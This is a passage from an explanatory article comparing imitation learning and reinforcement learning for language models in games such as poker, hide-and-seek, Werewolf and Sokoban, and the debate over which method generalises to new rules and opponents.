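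Other bargaining studies report that both imitation and RL can work against unseen opponents. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), a model fine-tuned on games against GPT and Gemini models consistently did better against an unseen DeepSeek seller than a prompting baseline did. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter model trained by RL generalised to stronger, unseen opponents and withstood hostile ones. The two studies used different tests and baselines, so their results can't be used to rank the methods.

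### A bad bet that the fine-tuned model hadn't seen

Records of equilibrium play lack unsound moves and the replies to them, and a poker experiment shows how this can hurt a language model trained on them. In *PokerBench*, Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on decisions calculated by equilibrium-finding programs. The model chose the equilibrium action and bet size in 78% of test situations, compared with 54% for GPT-4, but lost to GPT-4 overall when they played 1,000 hands.

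GPT-4 often made a "donk" bet, in which a player calls a raise before the first shared cards appear, then bets before the raiser acts once they do. Equilibrium players seldom do this because the raiser usually has the stronger hand, so the fine-tuned model had seen few examples of how to respond. GPT-4 made the bet in 15 hands and won all 15.

Fifteen hands are very few in a game with so much luck, and Zhuang and colleagues caution against relying on the size of GPT-4's overall lead. The training situations came from six-player poker, while the match had two players. GPT-4 was also more aggressive in general, which happened to suit an opponent that was too passive. An RL model trained by self-play might have had the same weakness, since good players would soon have stopped making donk bets against each other.

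*SpinGPT* (2025) describes a poker model that first learned to copy human play. Its developers considered that version limited to one human strategy from several years earlier, so they used offline RL to move it towards equilibrium play. This training may correct habits the model copied from humans, but hands played at equilibrium would still contain few donk bets.

### Imitation and RL in hide-and-seek

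*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) used a much simpler game. In each of 50 rounds, a seeker and a hider each choose one of two places. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's score is the opposite. A player who chooses by flipping a coin averages zero against any opponent.

The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on moves from games against six kinds of simulated opponent. The most sophisticated, ToM2, estimates how the other player is learning. They also tested a model trained by reinforcement learning, and used GPT-5.4 as a held-out opponent.

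| Model and role | Average score against ToM2 | Average score against GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, seeker | +2.3 | +1.9 |
| SFT, hider | −1.2 | −14.7 |
| RL, seeker | +1.0 | −8.6 |
| RL, hider | +0.5 | −17.5 |

The RL model did worse than the SFT model against GPT-5.4 in both roles, and its score also dropped further. As a hider, it lost about two rounds in three, while flipping a coin would have lost only about half. It scored more than 33 points in either role against an opponent that repeats a choice after winning and switches after losing. The RL model had learned to exploit a predictable player, but that skill didn't carry over to GPT-5.4.

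This is weak evidence against the common argument. The two models went through separate training programmes that weren't designed for comparison, and Xie and colleagues had no results for the RL model before its RL training. Each score also comes from only 20 matches.

RL has also improved play in social deduction games, where players hide which team they are on. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), self-play training raised the werewolf team's win rate in the game Werewolf from about 55% to 72%. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports gains in Werewolf and Avalon from rewarding models for reading other players correctly and influencing them. That study kept the win rate out of the reward and used it as a test, which guards against a model earning rewards without playing better but is not a test against new opponents.

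### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

The slogan comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. In one of their tasks, a model has to combine four playing cards into a sum that equals 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt explains this. In the other task, the model follows directions through a city. It trains with compass directions such as "north" and is tested with relative ones such as "left". These are the results under the changed rules:

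| Task | Starting model | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card figures are success rates, and the navigation figures are the share of correct steps. RL improved performance under rules the model hadn't trained on, while SFT made it worse every time. But RL started from a model that had already been through some SFT, which Chu and colleagues found necessary to make it answer in a stable format. The experiment therefore compares further imitation learning with RL after imitation learning.

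Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attribute much of the failure to training prompts that never change. They tested the card task and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In Sokoban, a model that had learned to answer "up", "down", "left" and "right" solved no puzzles when the prompt asked for numbers instead. When the researchers kept the new prompt but scored the old words as correct, the model solved 93%. It could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the instructions, which had been the same in every training example.

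They then gave the four directions random new names in each example. Here are some results for a Qwen model:

| Training | Original puzzles | Numbers as commands | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on moves | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT on moves, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 9% |
| SFT on reasoning and moves, varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 40% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 69% | 10% |

Varied prompts fixed the problem with the commands, and examples of reasoning helped with harder puzzles. Imitation with both did better than RL in nearly all of the paper's tests. However, the reasoning examples came from a model that had learned the task by RL, and those with wrong answers were removed. The RL model in the Sokoban comparison was also rewarded for matching an expert's move, not for solving the puzzle. The results show that good demonstrations can make imitation generalise well, but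 they don't clearly show that it generalises better than learning from outcomes.

Other replies also point to training conditions. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) argues that earlier comparisons often used short training runs, data of uneven quality or weak starting models. It also notes that many of them measured whether a model kept its old abilities, which is separate from whether it gained new ones. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts RL's advantage but proposes to close the gap by filtering the SFT data.

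### Reading a new rule and reading a new opponent

The lesson about fixed prompts probably applies to opponents too. If every transcript features the same opponent, a model can do well in training without taking into account how that opponent plays. Transcripts with varied opponents would encourage the model to use this information, much as varied commands encouraged the Sokoban model to use its instructions.

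But the prompt in these tasks states the new rule, whereas a player has to infer an opponent's habits from its moves. Xie and colleagues tested this difference by training a model to predict the opponent's next choice in hide-and-seek. Its error more than quadrupled when they removed the description of the opponent and left only the record of play. After further training with the description missing from half the examples, the error was nearly a third lower than after the same amount of training with the description always present. The improvement varied between opponents, and predictions for the simplest learning opponent got worse.

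A model can also play better without predicting its opponent better. One of the fine-tuned hide-and-seek models improved its scores against ToM2, but on a small set of recorded games its predictions of the opponent were worse than always guessing 50%. It had apparently learned responses that worked against the training opponents without learning to predict what an opponent would do.

GPT-5.4 also had more trouble inferring an opponent's thinking than using information about it. When Xie and colleagues told it what a simulated opponent believed about its next move, it chose the best action in 96% of decisions, up from 67%. Asking it to write down its estimate of those beliefs didn't reliably improve its predictions.
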